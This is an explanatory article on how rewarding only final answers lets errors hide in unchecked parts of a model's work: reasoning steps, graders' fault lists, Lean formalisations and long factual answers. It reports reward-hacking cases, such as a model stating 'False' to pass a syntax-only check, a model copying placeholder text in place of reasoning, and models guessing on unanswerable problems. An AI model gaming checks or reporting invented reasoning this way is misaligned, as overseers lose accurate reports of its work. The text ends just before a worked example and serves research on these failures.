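When solving a math problem, a model usually writes out its steps and then gives a final answer. A common training reward depends only on whether that answer matches a key, so the steps go unchecked. A program finds the answer, which the model often has to put in a box, and awards 1 point for a match and 0 otherwise.

A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets 1/4, which is correct and would earn the point. Crossing out the threes in 13/39 gives 1/9, but the right answer is 1/3.

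Models also reach correct answers by luck on much harder problems. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the AIME, an American school competition in which every answer is a whole number. The problem asks for the largest number that is less than the square of the diagonal BD for every rhombus with its corners on a certain hyperbola and its centre at the origin. The model Qwen2.5-32B wrongly assumed that the rhombus was a square, for which the squared diagonal is 960. It then got the coordinates of a corner wrong, which halved its result to 480, the correct answer.

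Training on final answers might make solutions with correct answers but unsound reasoning more common, because they earn full marks. It might also make them rarer, because sound reasoning is a more reliable way to earn those marks.

### The argument for spillover

Wen and colleagues argue that sound reasoning becomes more common. Their main assumption is that it leads to the right answer more often than unsound reasoning does. Let $p$ be the share of solutions with sound reasoning, $\alpha$ the chance that a sound solution ends in the right answer, and $\beta$ the same chance for an unsound one. When training compares each solution with others for the same problem, the average advantages are

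$$\text{sound: } \frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma} \qquad\qquad \text{unsound: } \frac{-p(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose 20% of solutions are sound, and that sound solutions reach the right answer 90% of the time and unsound ones 10%. The average advantage is then +1.46 for a sound solution and −0.36 for an unsound one. Training makes sound reasoning more likely, although the checker never reads it.

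However, the average for unsound solutions includes those with wrong answers. An unsound solution that reaches the right answer gets the same credit as a sound one. In the example, 18% of all solutions are sound and correct, while 8% are unsound but correct. On a harder problem where only 2% of solutions are sound, those figures become 1.8% and 9.8%. The theorem still holds, but unsound solutions now outnumber sound ones by more than five to one among those that receive the reward. Moya and colleagues' analysis of code suggests that accepted errors can multiply under these conditions, at least if the rewarded unsound solutions share a habit that the model can learn, such as guessing small whole numbers. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption can fail, and that training may then reinforce a model's existing biases.

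To test the argument, they needed a measure that counts reasoning as well as answers. The usual one, Pass@K, counts a problem as solved if at least one of $K$ attempts gives the right answer. Their version, CoT-Pass@K, requires an attempt with both a right answer and sound reasoning. (CoT stands for chain of thought.) If a model makes $G$ attempts and $D$ of them meet both conditions, then

$$\text{CoT-Pass@}K = 1 - \frac{\binom{G-D}{K}}{\binom{G}{K}}$$

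Suppose two of four attempts have the right answer, and only one of those two has sound reasoning. If two of the four are picked at random, the probability that at least one has the right answer is 5/6, but the probability that they include the sound solution is only 1/2.

Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version that other researchers had trained on about 17,000 maths problems, rewarding only correct final answers. An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model judged the reasoning in each solution three times. Given up to 1,024 attempts at each AIME problem, the original model caught up with the trained one on Pass@K, which requires at least one attempt with a correct final answer. On CoT-Pass@K, which requires the reasoning in that attempt to be correct too, the trained model stayed ahead at every number of attempts, on both the 2024 and 2025 competitions. The difference was smaller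 on two easier benchmarks, and the trained model showed no improvement on a third that contains many physics problems.

They also repeated the training and tracked the model's reasoning. Among right answers, the share with sound reasoning began to rise within the first 20 steps. By step 400, the model almost always answered most of the training questions correctly, but on those questions the median share of right answers with sound reasoning was still only about 0.7. More training of this kind can't fix the rest, because when every answer in a group passes, each answer has an advantage of zero.

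Whether this looks like an improvement depends on which solutions one counts. Suppose a model starts with 20 right answers in 100, ten of them soundly reasoned, and ends with 100 right answers, 70 of them soundly reasoned. If every solution with a wrong answer contains a faulty step, unsound solutions have fallen from 90 to 30, which is spillover with a displacement ratio of −0.75. But unsound solutions with a right answer, which pass the check, have risen from 10 to 30.

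The judge could also be missing errors. The trained model may have learned to write reasoning that this particular judge accepts, though it had no direct incentive to, since the judge played no part in training. Wen and colleagues therefore ran a test that doesn't depend on the judge. They trained fresh copies of the original model to imitate solutions from different stages of training. Copies that imitated later solutions scored better on AIME, and those that imitated the final model's solutions nearly matched its score. This suggests that the later solutions contain more useful reasoning, but the test measures usefulness by final answers, so it can't show that every step is valid.

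The benefit may be limited to models that haven't yet learned to reason at length. For a 7-billion-parameter model that had already learned from a stronger model's solutions, further training on maths answers made no clear difference to CoT-Pass@K when the number of attempts was large.

### Reasoning that the answer does not depend on

The written steps may also have little to do with how a model reaches its answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested for this with two measures in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*.

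The first, Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR), cuts the reasoning off after $k$ tokens and makes the model answer immediately. Let $p_k$ be the probability it then gives to its eventual answer, and $p_T$ the probability after all $T$ tokens of reasoning. CIR is the average difference between the two:

$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same. If the model already gives its answer a probability near 1 before it writes any reasoning, CIR is close to zero.

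The second measure, Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR), tests whether someone else could follow the reasoning. Software deletes the answer from the text, and another model tries to work out the answer twice, once with the original question and once without. SR is 1 if the model reaches the same answer both times and 0 otherwise.

Yu and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on 40 kinds of task, from geometry to small Sudoku puzzles, rewarding only the final answer. CIR fell on 19 of the tasks and SR fell on 17. On tasks where both ended up low, a model that answered without reasoning did about five percentage points better. In the most extreme case, a Llama model was trained on futoshiki, a number puzzle, with a prompt that showed the format using the placeholder "reasoning process here". By the end of training, the model copied those words instead of writing any reasoning.

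Scores on these measures don't show how many errors a model makes. The placeholder scores low but contains no false steps. A solution that crosses out the sixes in 16/64 could score well on both measures, because the answer depends on that step and a reader could easily follow it. The falls in scores therefore show that the reasoning became less informative, which makes errors harder to find, but they aren't evidence of displacement.

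Yu and colleagues found two remedies. On eight of the worst tasks, they first had the model imitate a few step-by-step explanations by a stronger model. With 64 examples, CIR ended at about 0.4 instead of 0.05, and SR at about 0.65 instead of below 0.1. The other remedy adds one of the measures to the reward:

$$r = r_{\text{answer}} + \alpha\,\text{SR} \qquad \text{or} \qquad r = r_{\text{answer}} + \beta\,\text{CIR}$$

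Rewarding either measure generally raised the other too, and accuracy stayed about the same. A model could inflate its SR score by copying the question into its reasoning, so the researchers also scored the results with a stricter version that removes any restatement of the question, and the gains remained. But the SR reward is for clarity, so a clear but invalid argument can still earn it.

### Why the results differ

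The experiments used different starting models, tasks and measures of reasoning.

| Experiment | Starting model | Right answers | Change in reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, competition maths | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | Rose to nearly 100% on most training questions | Sound share of right answers rose to about 0.7 |
| Yu and colleagues, hard school maths | Small instruction-tuned model | 11% to 56% | CIR 0.23 to 0.51, SR 0.23 to 0.42 |
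| Yu and colleagues, 40 mixed tasks | Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | Rose by varying amounts | CIR fell on 19 tasks, SR on 17 |
| Palandye and colleagues, grade-school maths | Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 33% to 54% | Valid solutions fell from 56% to 40% |

The task seems to matter most. If a model can learn to solve a puzzle without writing anything down, the reward does not favour useful written steps. Hard maths problems usually require intermediate results, so a model whose written reasoning is poor will often get the answer wrong. This fits Yu and colleagues' finding that, among the 40 tasks, CIR and SR rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. Both measures also rose on hard school maths, where accuracy improved by 45 points. These results are therefore compatible with those of Wen and colleagues.

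Longer training seems to improve reasoning on hard maths problems. In Wen and colleagues' run, the average share of right answers with sound reasoning rose steadily throughout training. But on the eight worst tasks in Yu and colleagues' experiment, CIR fell early and stayed low. Extra training may therefore help little when a model can complete the task without the reasoning.

The result that most resembles displacement comes from the smallest model. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, found that an answer-only reward raised accuracy by about 21 points while the share of valid solutions fell by 16 points. At face value, that gives a displacement ratio of about 0.75. However, they judged validity on only 45 questions, and the number of valid solutions fell from 25 to 18, which could easily be chance. They also describe the untrained model as answering directly,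 which would leave it fewer steps to get wrong.

They also tried rewarding steps, using a program that compared each intermediate calculation with a worked solution and rewarded the share that matched. Accuracy rose to 64%, but only 10 of the 45 solutions were valid, a fall too large to be explained by chance. The solutions had become long and often contradicted themselves. The program checked the numbers but not the logic connecting them. The share of matching calculations also fell, from 79% to 64%, so errors didn't simply move from the numbers to the logic. A reward that gave 90% of its weight to steps and 10% to the answer worked much better, with 27 valid solutions and 61% accuracy.

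Memorised problems can also distort these comparisons. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, showed models the first 80% of a problem and asked them to complete it. Qwen2.5-32B then gave the right answer for 60% of problems from MATH-500, a popular benchmark, but for only 3.3% from the 2025 AIME. A model that remembers an answer can attach any reasoning to it, which might explain why Wen and colleagues found little difference on MATH-500. Their result on the 2025 AIME is more convincing because memorisation is less likely to have affected it.

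### False statements and problems without an answer

A model can also reach a right answer through a false statement of fact. Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, argue that rewarding a model only for its final answer makes such statements more common. They compared DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning. On TruthfulQA, V3 answered 53.0% of questions truthfully and R1 answered 45.2%. On HaluEval, which asks a model to pick the correct one of two answers, V3 scored 70.6% and R1 scored 51.8%. They read 200 of R1's answers to HaluEval questions that only V3 had answered correctly, and traced most of the errors to incorrect reasoning steps.

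All 200 of those final answers were wrong, so they can't show how often false steps lead to correct answers. The two models also differ in more than the reward, and several of the other "reasoning models" in the comparison were trained only to imitate R1's solutions.

Li and Ng propose three causes. When right answers are rare, the training signal is mostly zero with occasional large jumps, which makes learning unstable. The model also has to keep trying varied answers, many of which will be false. Finally, a model that always gives the same wrong answer gets no signal to change. The first and third causes better explain why errors might persist than why they would increase.

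Their remedy uses a second model to compare each sentence of the reasoning with reference texts and score it 1 if the texts support it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 otherwise. Training then penalizes a contradicted sentence even when the final answer is right. On the same training data, this produced more factual reasoning than an answer-only reward and also did better on maths. The comparison doesn't show whether the answer-only reward made the reasoning less factual than it was before training.

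Rewarding only final answers does clearer harm when a problem has no answer. In one school problem, someone writes consecutive whole numbers starting with 1 on a blackboard and erases one, and the remaining numbers average 35 7/17. The erased number is 7. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) deleted the words "starting with 1", which makes the problem impossible to solve. A model trained on final answers assumed there were 18 numbers, did the arithmetic correctly and answered 37.

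An ordinary reward based only on the final answer gives zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so any guess with a chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. Song and colleagues trained four small models this way, then gave them 246 unanswerable problems with an instruction to say if they didn't know. The models declined to answer at most 2% of the problems. The researchers report that this kind of training can cut refusal rates by more than 80%.

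They then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded the models for declining those. Three of the models now declined 73% to 90% of the unanswerable test problems. The fourth, a 1.5-billion-parameter maths model, declined only 1%. The three also declined unanswerable questions about facts much more often, though the training hadn't included such questions. Accuracy fell modestly on most benchmarks, but by 3 to 10 points on one set of 40 competition problems.

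This change in willingness to answer can look like a change in knowledge. To separate the two, Tu and colleagues counted the factual questions each model left unanswered and compared accuracy only on questions that all the related models had attempted.

| Model | Questions not attempted | Accuracy on shared questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, ordinary version | 2,492 | 17.4% |
| After imitating a reasoning model | 76 | 17.5% |
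| After reinforcement learning | 63 | 17.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 480 | 27.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 81 | 34.6% |

The Qwen model trained by reinforcement learning attempted 2,429 more questions than the ordinary version. Even if it got 17% of these right, it would give about 2,000 more wrong answers with no loss of knowledge. Someone who counts only wrong answers would call that displacement. Training by imitation alone had almost the same effect, so the reward can't be the only cause.

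The same thing may explain part of Li and Ng's result on TruthfulQA, where a model can avoid a falsehood by saying nothing informative, but it can't easily explain the larger fall on HaluEval, where the model chooses between two answers.

### Shortcuts on the hardest problems

Fully trained models often reach right answers without working them out. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, checked solutions to problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry for shortcuts such as guessing a formula, extending a pattern from a few cases, or recalling a likely answer and checking only that it fits. A panel of language models flagged the following shares of all solutions, some of which had wrong answers.

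| Problems | Mathematics | All three subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0.5% | 2.2% |
| Competition | 38.3% | 28.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions | 41.3% | 37.4% |

Part of the increase arises because the researchers tested weaker models only on the harder problems. When only the strongest version of each model is included, the rates for all subjects were 2.2%, 16.1% and 26.3%. Among answers that counted as correct, the flagged share ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1, the weakest model in the study.

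Ren and colleagues describe their shortcut rates as lower bounds. In a test against expert judgments, the panel missed 39% of real shortcuts and wrongly flagged 17% of clean solutions. But at those error rates, it would undercount shortcuts only if more than about 30% of solutions contained them, because below that level false alarms would outnumber misses.

Some of the flagged reasoning is sound. In one problem, the model had to find six consecutive primes whose product was a given 32-digit number. It took the sixth root, tested numbers near 200,162 and multiplied the primes it found until the product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because it replaces the number theory the problem was meant to test. But a whole number has only one set of prime factors, so the matching product proves the answer.

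Newer models mostly use fewer shortcuts than older ones, whereas one might expect them to use more if training on final answers steadily pushed models towards shortcuts. The flagged share fell from 49.5% for GPT-5.1 to 37.0% for GPT-5.4, and from 20.7% for Gemini 2.5 to 13.4% for Gemini 3.1. For Claude Opus it fell from 50.3% in version 4.5 to 20.4% in version 4.7, then rose to 35.2% in version 4.8. These versions differ in many ways, so the trend doesn't isolate the effect of rewarding final answers.

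The researchers also tried telling models not to use shortcuts and allowing them to say that they couldn't solve a problem rigorously. Under the strictest version of this prompt, accuracy across the three subjects fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, and models declined to answer 22.5% of the problems. Correct answers that relied on a shortcut fell from 6.8% of all solutions to 2.0%, and correct answers without one fell from 34.7% to 31.3%.

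### A grader that could invent faults

Many mathematical problems ask for a proof, so there is no final number to compare with an answer key. Software can check proofs written in a formal language, but mathematicians usually write them in ordinary prose. The Chinese company DeepSeek therefore trained a language model to grade prose proofs, and found that the reward used to train it left the grader's own claims unchecked. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem and how the team dealt with it.

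The grader reads a proof, lists its faults and gives a score $s'$ of 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or omissions, or 0 for one with a fatal flaw. Mathematicians had already given each training proof a score $s$. As long as the grader used the required format, its reward was

$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

This formula compares only the two scores, so it doesn't check the list of faults that should justify the grader's score. Suppose a proof deserves 0.5 because it skips a case. A grader that gives 0.5 and identifies the missing case earns the full reward, and so does one that gives 0.5 and reports a division by zero that isn't there.

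To close this gap, mathematicians rated a set of the grader's reports for whether the faults were real and justified the score. DeepSeek used these ratings to train a second model, the meta-verifier, which does the same job automatically. It then trained the grader again with the new rating as part of the reward:

$$R = R_{\text{format}} \times R_{\text{score}} \times R_{\text{meta}}$$

Because the terms multiply, a right score with a worthless list of faults now earns nothing.

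On proofs that DeepSeek had set aside for validation, the average quality of the grader's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, which closed almost three-quarters of the gap to perfect quality. The grader's scores, which were the checked claim, stayed as accurate as before. If accurate scoring and honest fault-finding had drawn on the same limited effort, as in Holmstrom and Milgrom's example of the teacher, the scores should have become less accurate.

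The meta-verifier that measured the improvement had also supplied the reward, so the grader may partly have learned to write what the meta-verifier scores highly. DeepSeek also doesn't report the quality of the reports before it began rewarding accurate scores. The original reward let the grader invent faults without penalty, but it may not have made the grader invent more of them. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the added reward improved the reports than that the original reward pushed errors into them.

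DeepSeek used the improved grader to train a model that writes proofs. When asked to assess its own work, this model tended to call a proof correct even if the grader could easily find flaws in it. Its reward therefore included a self-assessment:

$$R = R_{\text{format}} \times (0.76\,R_{\text{proof}} + 0.24\,R_{\text{self}})$$

$R_{\text{proof}}$ is the grader's score for the proof. $R_{\text{self}}$ is high when the model predicts that score accurately and the faults it lists are real. A model that writes a worthless proof and admits it can earn 0.24, while one that calls the same proof perfect earns nothing. A correct proof with an accurate assessment earns 1. As with OpenAI's confessions, the model is rewarded for admitting failure without weakening its incentive to succeed.

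The finished model could then revise a proof until it found no more faults. For the hardest problems, DeepSeek generated many proofs at once and kept improving them until one passed 64 separate checks or the system reached a limit of 16 rounds. Human experts graded the best proofs for the 2024 Putnam, a competition for North American undergraduates. They judged 11 of the 12 problems completely solved and found only minor errors in the twelfth. The proofs scored 118 points out of 120, while the best human contestant scored 90.

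## Machine-checked proofs of the wrong statement

A program called a proof assistant can check every step of a proof written in a formal language. Lean is a widely used proof assistant. Its small core, the kernel, accepts a proof only if each step follows from the axioms or from results already proved. This check is much stronger than comparing a final answer with an answer key or running code on a few inputs, because an accepted proof holds for every case its statement covers.

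But someone first has to translate the statement from English into Lean, and the kernel never sees the English. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a Google DeepMind collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, defines a misformalisation as a formal statement that doesn't faithfully capture the intended one. Here are two attempts to state that there are infinitely many primes:

```lean
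theorem primes_faithful : ∀ n : ℕ, ∃ p : ℕ, n ≤ p ∧ p.Prime :=
  Nat.exists_infinite_primes

theorem primes_trivial : ∀ n : ℕ, ∃ p : ℕ, n ≤ p → p.Prime :=
  fun _ => ⟨2, fun _ => Nat.prime_two⟩
```

The first theorem means that for every whole number $n$ there is a prime $p$ at least as large as $n$. Its proof uses a theorem from Lean's library. The second has an arrow, meaning "if … then", where the first has "and", so it means that for every $n$ there is some $p$ such that, if $p$ is at least $n$, then $p$ is prime. Choosing $p = 2$ always works because 2 is prime. Lean accepts both proofs, but the second theorem would hold even if 2 were the only prime.

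Lean can certify that a file is well formed and that its proof is complete. A judge is still needed to decide whether the formal statement matches the English, and Jana, Hoang and colleagues (2026) point out in *AIPROVER* that no program can decide this in every case.

### Training with one check removed

The clearest evidence of displacement in training comes from a model that translated problems into Lean. In *FormaRL*, Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 859 problems from miniF2F, which covers school-level and competition mathematics, and ProofNet, which covers undergraduate mathematics. They used only the English problems, not the human translations into Lean that come with them. The model wrote statements without proofs, ending each with `sorry`, which Lean accepts in place of a proof.

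Each statement earned a reward of 1 if it passed two checks and 0 otherwise. Lean's compiler checked whether the statement was well formed, and another language model, DeepSeek-V3, judged whether it matched the English problem. Training compared each output with others for the same problem and omitted the usual penalty for moving far from the starting model.

Huang and colleagues then repeated the training with each check removed in turn. They tested the resulting models on ProofNet's 371 problems, using a smaller Qwen model to judge agreement.

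| Checks in the reward | Compiles | Agrees with the problem | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 4.04% |
| Syntax and agreement | 35.58% | 57.14% | 26.15% |
| Syntax only | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Agreement only | 0.27% | 74.66% | 0% |

One problem is to prove that a certain kind of function on the complex numbers is constant if its imaginary part is constant. The model trained on syntax alone wrote a theorem named `realPartConstantImpliesConstant` that stated only `False`. Lean ignores the name, and `False` is a well-formed statement. The model had learned to give the same simple statement regardless of the problem. The model trained on agreement alone copied English from the problem into its output. The judge often accepted this, but only one of the 371 outputs compiled.

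This is direct evidence of displacement because the training runs differed only in the reward, and the researchers measured unchecked errors on the same problems. Before training, at least 15 of the 371 statements matched their problems, because 15 passed both checks. After training on syntax alone, none matched. Errors of meaning therefore rose by at least 15 while syntax errors fell by at most 356, so the displacement ratio is at least 0.04. It may be much higher, because a draft can match its problem without compiling. The syntax-only model made 239 fewer syntax errors and 212 more errors of meaning than the model trained on both checks.

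Errors also shifted in the other direction. When training rewarded only agreement, the number of statements that compiled fell from at least 15 to one. Training on either check alone left the model with no usable statements.

The effect is so strong because `False` compiles everywhere, so this one output can earn the reward on every problem. A faulty leap-year function that passes an incomplete set of tests works for only one exercise. In FormaRL, legitimate success was also rare at first, which made the shortcut more valuable, and there was no penalty for using it.

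Requiring a complete proof would have ruled out `False`, which has no proof, but the model could have switched to `True`, which can be proved in one word.

Weakening the agreement check had a milder effect. Huang and colleagues replaced DeepSeek-V3 with the smaller Qwen judge during training, then tested the models on 1,000 problems from other textbooks, with up to 16 attempts each. The share of problems with a statement that compiled rose from 66.7% to 79.8%, but the share with a statement that also agreed with the original problem fell from 33.6% to 31.3%. The number of statements that compiled but had the wrong meaning therefore rose from 331 to 485. With one attempt per problem, the models trained with the weaker judge produced slightly more correct statements and also more wrong ones.

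Even the model trained on both checks was probably less accurate than the table suggests. In a sample of the model's statements that compiled, the Qwen judge accepted 50.4% and human reviewers accepted 38.8%. The gap was about as large for an earlier system (37.4% versus 25.0%), so the training doesn't seem to have taught the model to exploit the judge's errors.

### Rewarding and repairing meaning

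Later systems also check meaning. In *ReForm*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write a statement, criticise it and revise it until it found no more faults. As in FormaRL, they rewarded the final statement only if it compiled and a judge found that it matched the problem. They rewarded the criticisms separately for accuracy, since otherwise the model could approve everything it wrote. This second reward resembles DeepSeek's reward for graders that report real faults.

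Training combines the two rewards by working backwards from the end:

$$G_t = \text{clip}(r_t + \gamma\,G_{t+1},\; r_{\min},\; r_{\max})$$

Here $r_t$ is 1 if the criticism in round $t$ is accurate and 0 otherwise, and $G_{t+1}$ combines all later rewards, including the one for the final statement. The factor $\gamma$ can reduce the weight of later rewards, and the clip keeps the total within the range of a single reward. A model that correctly finds a fault but fails to repair it is still rewarded for finding it. ReForm beat the strongest earlier systems by an average of 22.6 percentage points on four benchmarks.

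People also make mistakes in translation. Experts working with Chen and colleagues found errors of meaning in 16.4% of the human-written statements in miniF2F and 38.5% of those in ProofNet.

Hirtz, Jafarrahmani and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, repair statements without training the model. Their system writes a statement in four stages, then revises it using the compiler's error messages and a second model's comments on its meaning. They compared this with a version that received only the compiler's messages. They tested both on 300 competition problems, with no solutions provided, and used a separate model to judge the statements' meaning.

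| Feedback | Compiles | Compiles and matches | Matches, whether or not it compiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 29.7% | 45.3% |
| Compiler only | 95.7% | 42.7% | 42.7% to 47.0% |
| Compiler and meaning | 94.7% | 50.3% | 54.0% |

The range in the second row follows from the other figures, since no more than the 4.3% that didn't compile could have matched. That range gives a displacement ratio between −0.05 and 0.08, so compiler feedback fixed the syntax and left the overall number of errors in meaning almost unchanged. Hirtz and colleagues warn that such repairs often drop or trivialise conditions to make a statement compile. If that happened here, other repairs must have offset most of the errors it introduced. The contrast with FormaRL suggests that a syntax check is much less dangerous as feedback on a draft than as the only reward in training.

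Feedback on meaning can make the system that uses it look better than it is. When Hirtz and colleagues supplied solutions to the problems, adding this feedback raised the share of statements that compiled and satisfied the system's own judge from 74.7% to 93.7%. The share rose only from 75.0% to 77.3% when the separate judge assessed the statements.

Many competition problems also ask for an unknown number, but a Lean theorem has to make a claim. A model without the solution can guess the number or state only that a suitable number exists. When a single prompt produced the whole statement, the model put a guessed answer into 70.9% of its theorems, even with both kinds of feedback. Sage reduced this to 2.7%. The reduction came from the four stages, since they cut guessing to 1.0% without any feedback. But a statement that an answer exists can be too weak, because a prover can sometimes prove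 it without finding the answer.

### How reliable are the judges of meaning?

FormaRL, ReForm and Sage rely on language models to compare Lean with English. *SHADOWBENCH* (Han, Kim and colleagues, August 2026) tested such judges on 178 problems from postgraduate to research level.

They also developed a test that uses Lean itself. For each problem, experts and a language model prepare "shadows", simpler statements that together are equivalent to the intended theorem. If the theorem is that every multiple of 6 is divisible by 2 and by 3, one shadow covers divisibility by 2 and the other divisibility by 3. A translation passes if Lean can confirm that it implies each shadow and that the shadows together imply it. A translation that omits divisibility by 3 fails because it doesn't imply the second shadow.

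The best system, Claude Code running Opus 4.8 with extra tools for Lean, had to write both the statement and its proof. Lean accepted 110 of its 178 outputs, but only 20 passed the shadow test. Another 20 followed from the intended theorem without implying all of it, which can happen when a translation drops a conclusion or adds an assumption.

Two mathematicians reviewed outputs that Lean had accepted from six systems, and judged 17.8% of them correct. The shadow test's verdicts matched theirs 98.8% of the time. The verdicts of a panel of three language models, each voting three times, matched theirs 78.5% of the time, which is lower than the 82.2% that rejecting everything would have scored. The panel accepted only 9.3% of the correct statements, and 76.5% of the statements it accepted were wrong.

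The panel did much better on ProofNet's shorter statements, where it accepted 88.9% of the correct ones, and 86.5% of those it accepted were correct. FormaRL trained on short statements like these, for which a language model can give a useful reward. On ShadowBench's problems, a reward based on this panel would mostly go to incorrect statements.

Jana and colleagues avoid this problem in training by comparing the model's statement with a reference statement. Their program tries to prove in Lean that the two imply each other. A complete proof of an unrelated theorem earns 0.30, an incomplete proof of the right theorem earns 0.50, and a complete proof of the right theorem earns at least 0.90. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) has a similar rule for reviewers. They count a faithful statement as progress even without a proof, but must undo an unfaithful one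 even if it has a proof.

Newer systems make fewer errors of meaning. Jana and colleagues gave Claude Code with Opus 5 four attempts at each of 771 difficult theorems, and it produced a complete proof of the right statement for 41.9% of them. With their own system as a helper, it did so for 79.8%. Language models judged the meaning here too, but a translation counted only if two of them accepted it in two separate comparisons.

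### Erdős Problem 124

The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of open problems, which Thomas Bloom catalogues on a website. In November 2025, Boris Alexeev gave the Lean statement of Problem 124 to Aristotle, an AI system made by Harmonic. Aristotle found a proof within hours, and Lean accepted it.

On 30 November, Nguyễn (2025) asked other Lean users in *Erdos 124 AI Solution* whether this was a big deal. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, replied within an hour that someone who knew the problem had to confirm first that the statement was correct. About two and a half hours later, Bloom explained that Erdős had posed two versions of the problem. Aristotle had proved the easier one, which appears in two problem collections from 1997. The harder version, from a 1996 paper, seemed untouched.

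The Lean statement had also included an unintended extra assumption, according to *Formal Conjectures*, but Aristotle's proof didn't use it. The more important error was probably in Erdős's own statement of the problem. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao as saying that Erdős had left out a key condition, which made the problem follow from a known result. Nobody had noticed until Alexeev ran Aristotle on it. Bloom thought Erdős might have miswritten the harder question, though he called this speculation.

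Something similar happened in January 2026 with Problem 728. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that the website's wording was vague, and that Aristotle's first proof settled a reading that Erdős might not have meant. Two days later, Aristotle proved a revised version.

An AI system can also add assumptions while translating a proof. *An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol spent eight days translating almost an entire paper into Lean. The work exposed gaps in the original arguments that several AI reviews had missed. But a later comparison with the manuscript showed that two parts of the main theorem still depended on assumptions the model hadn't derived from those in the paper.

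### Reading the statement

In each of these cases, people found the problem by reading the statement, without having to check the proof. *LeanMarathon* (2026) mentions a formal proof for another Erdős problem that took an AI agent roughly 4,000 lines of Lean. The statement of such a problem often takes only a few lines, so a mathematician who knows Lean can read it and any special definitions it uses in a small fraction of the time needed to check the proof by hand. The unchecked part is therefore small. In a legal brief, by contrast, someone still has to read the opinion behind every citation that passes a lookup.

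Even so, errors in a definition can be easy to miss. One definition in the DeepMind collection required every coefficient of a polynomial to be odd. In Lean, a polynomial also has a coefficient of zero for every power above its highest one, and zero is even, so no polynomial met the definition. This was one of 291 misformalisations the maintainers had fixed by the time they described the project. To catch such mistakes, they encourage contributors to prove simple facts about each new definition.

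They also run AI provers on the whole collection and inspect the results, which mostly reveal misformalisations. This is unsurprising, because a broken statement is often much easier to prove or disprove than the open problem it should express. Searching for proofs therefore helps to correct the statements too, but this spillover depends on someone reading the results.

People had reviewed the statements of the best-known recent results before the proofs existed. OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, uses the collection's statement, changing only technical details such as notation. Formal proofs of statements already in the collection confirmed a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and a solution to the Hopf problem. Jana and colleagues report that mathematicians supplied the target statements for the Lean proof of Fermat's last theorem.

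Authors can make this reading easier by keeping the statement separate from the proof. *Parity of $k$-differentials in genus zero and one* (2026) puts them in different files and uses a program to confirm that the proof matches the statement. The paper also explains a difference that could confuse readers. Its formula rounds a fraction down, but the Lean version has no rounding symbol because Lean's division of whole numbers already rounds down.

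## Rewards for factual accuracy in long answers

A long answer to an ordinary question makes dozens of claims in prose, so a program that checks it must first identify them, whereas a proof assistant starts from one formal statement. Developers now use such programs to provide training rewards. Unlike a reward for citing papers that exist, these rewards depend on the answer's claims about the world, but they still leave part of the answer unchecked.

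### From an answer to a score

VeriScore, which Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) describe in *VERISCORE*, is the checker behind several of these rewards. It works in four steps:

1. A language model goes through the answer sentence by sentence and lists the verifiable claims. Each describes a single event or state, such as "Gideon came from Missouri".
2. A program searches Google for each claim and keeps up to ten results.
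3. A model decides whether the results support the claim.
4. The program divides the number of supported claims, $S$, by the total number of claims, $T$.

VeriScore's splitter is designed to ignore advice, fiction and subjective opinions. It finds about two claims per sentence in biographies and almost none in short stories. Earlier checkers listed everything, including statements such as "3.2 is a number".

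Some claims are hard to split into smaller ones. One example is the claim that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent for impeaching presidents only over serious misconduct, not political disagreements. This is an interpretation of what the impeachment led to, and a search may not show whether it is true.

An unsupported claim isn't necessarily false. When people checked 320 claims against search results, the results supported 55%, contradicted less than 3% and left the rest unsettled. VeriScore counts both contradicted and unsettled claims as unsupported. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) compared its verdicts with those of two human annotators. Where the annotators agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. A reward based on VeriScore therefore discourages some true claims, probably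 including many that are hard to find online.

### Three ways to raise the score

Suppose someone asks who Clarence Earl Gideon was, and a model answers in six sentences:

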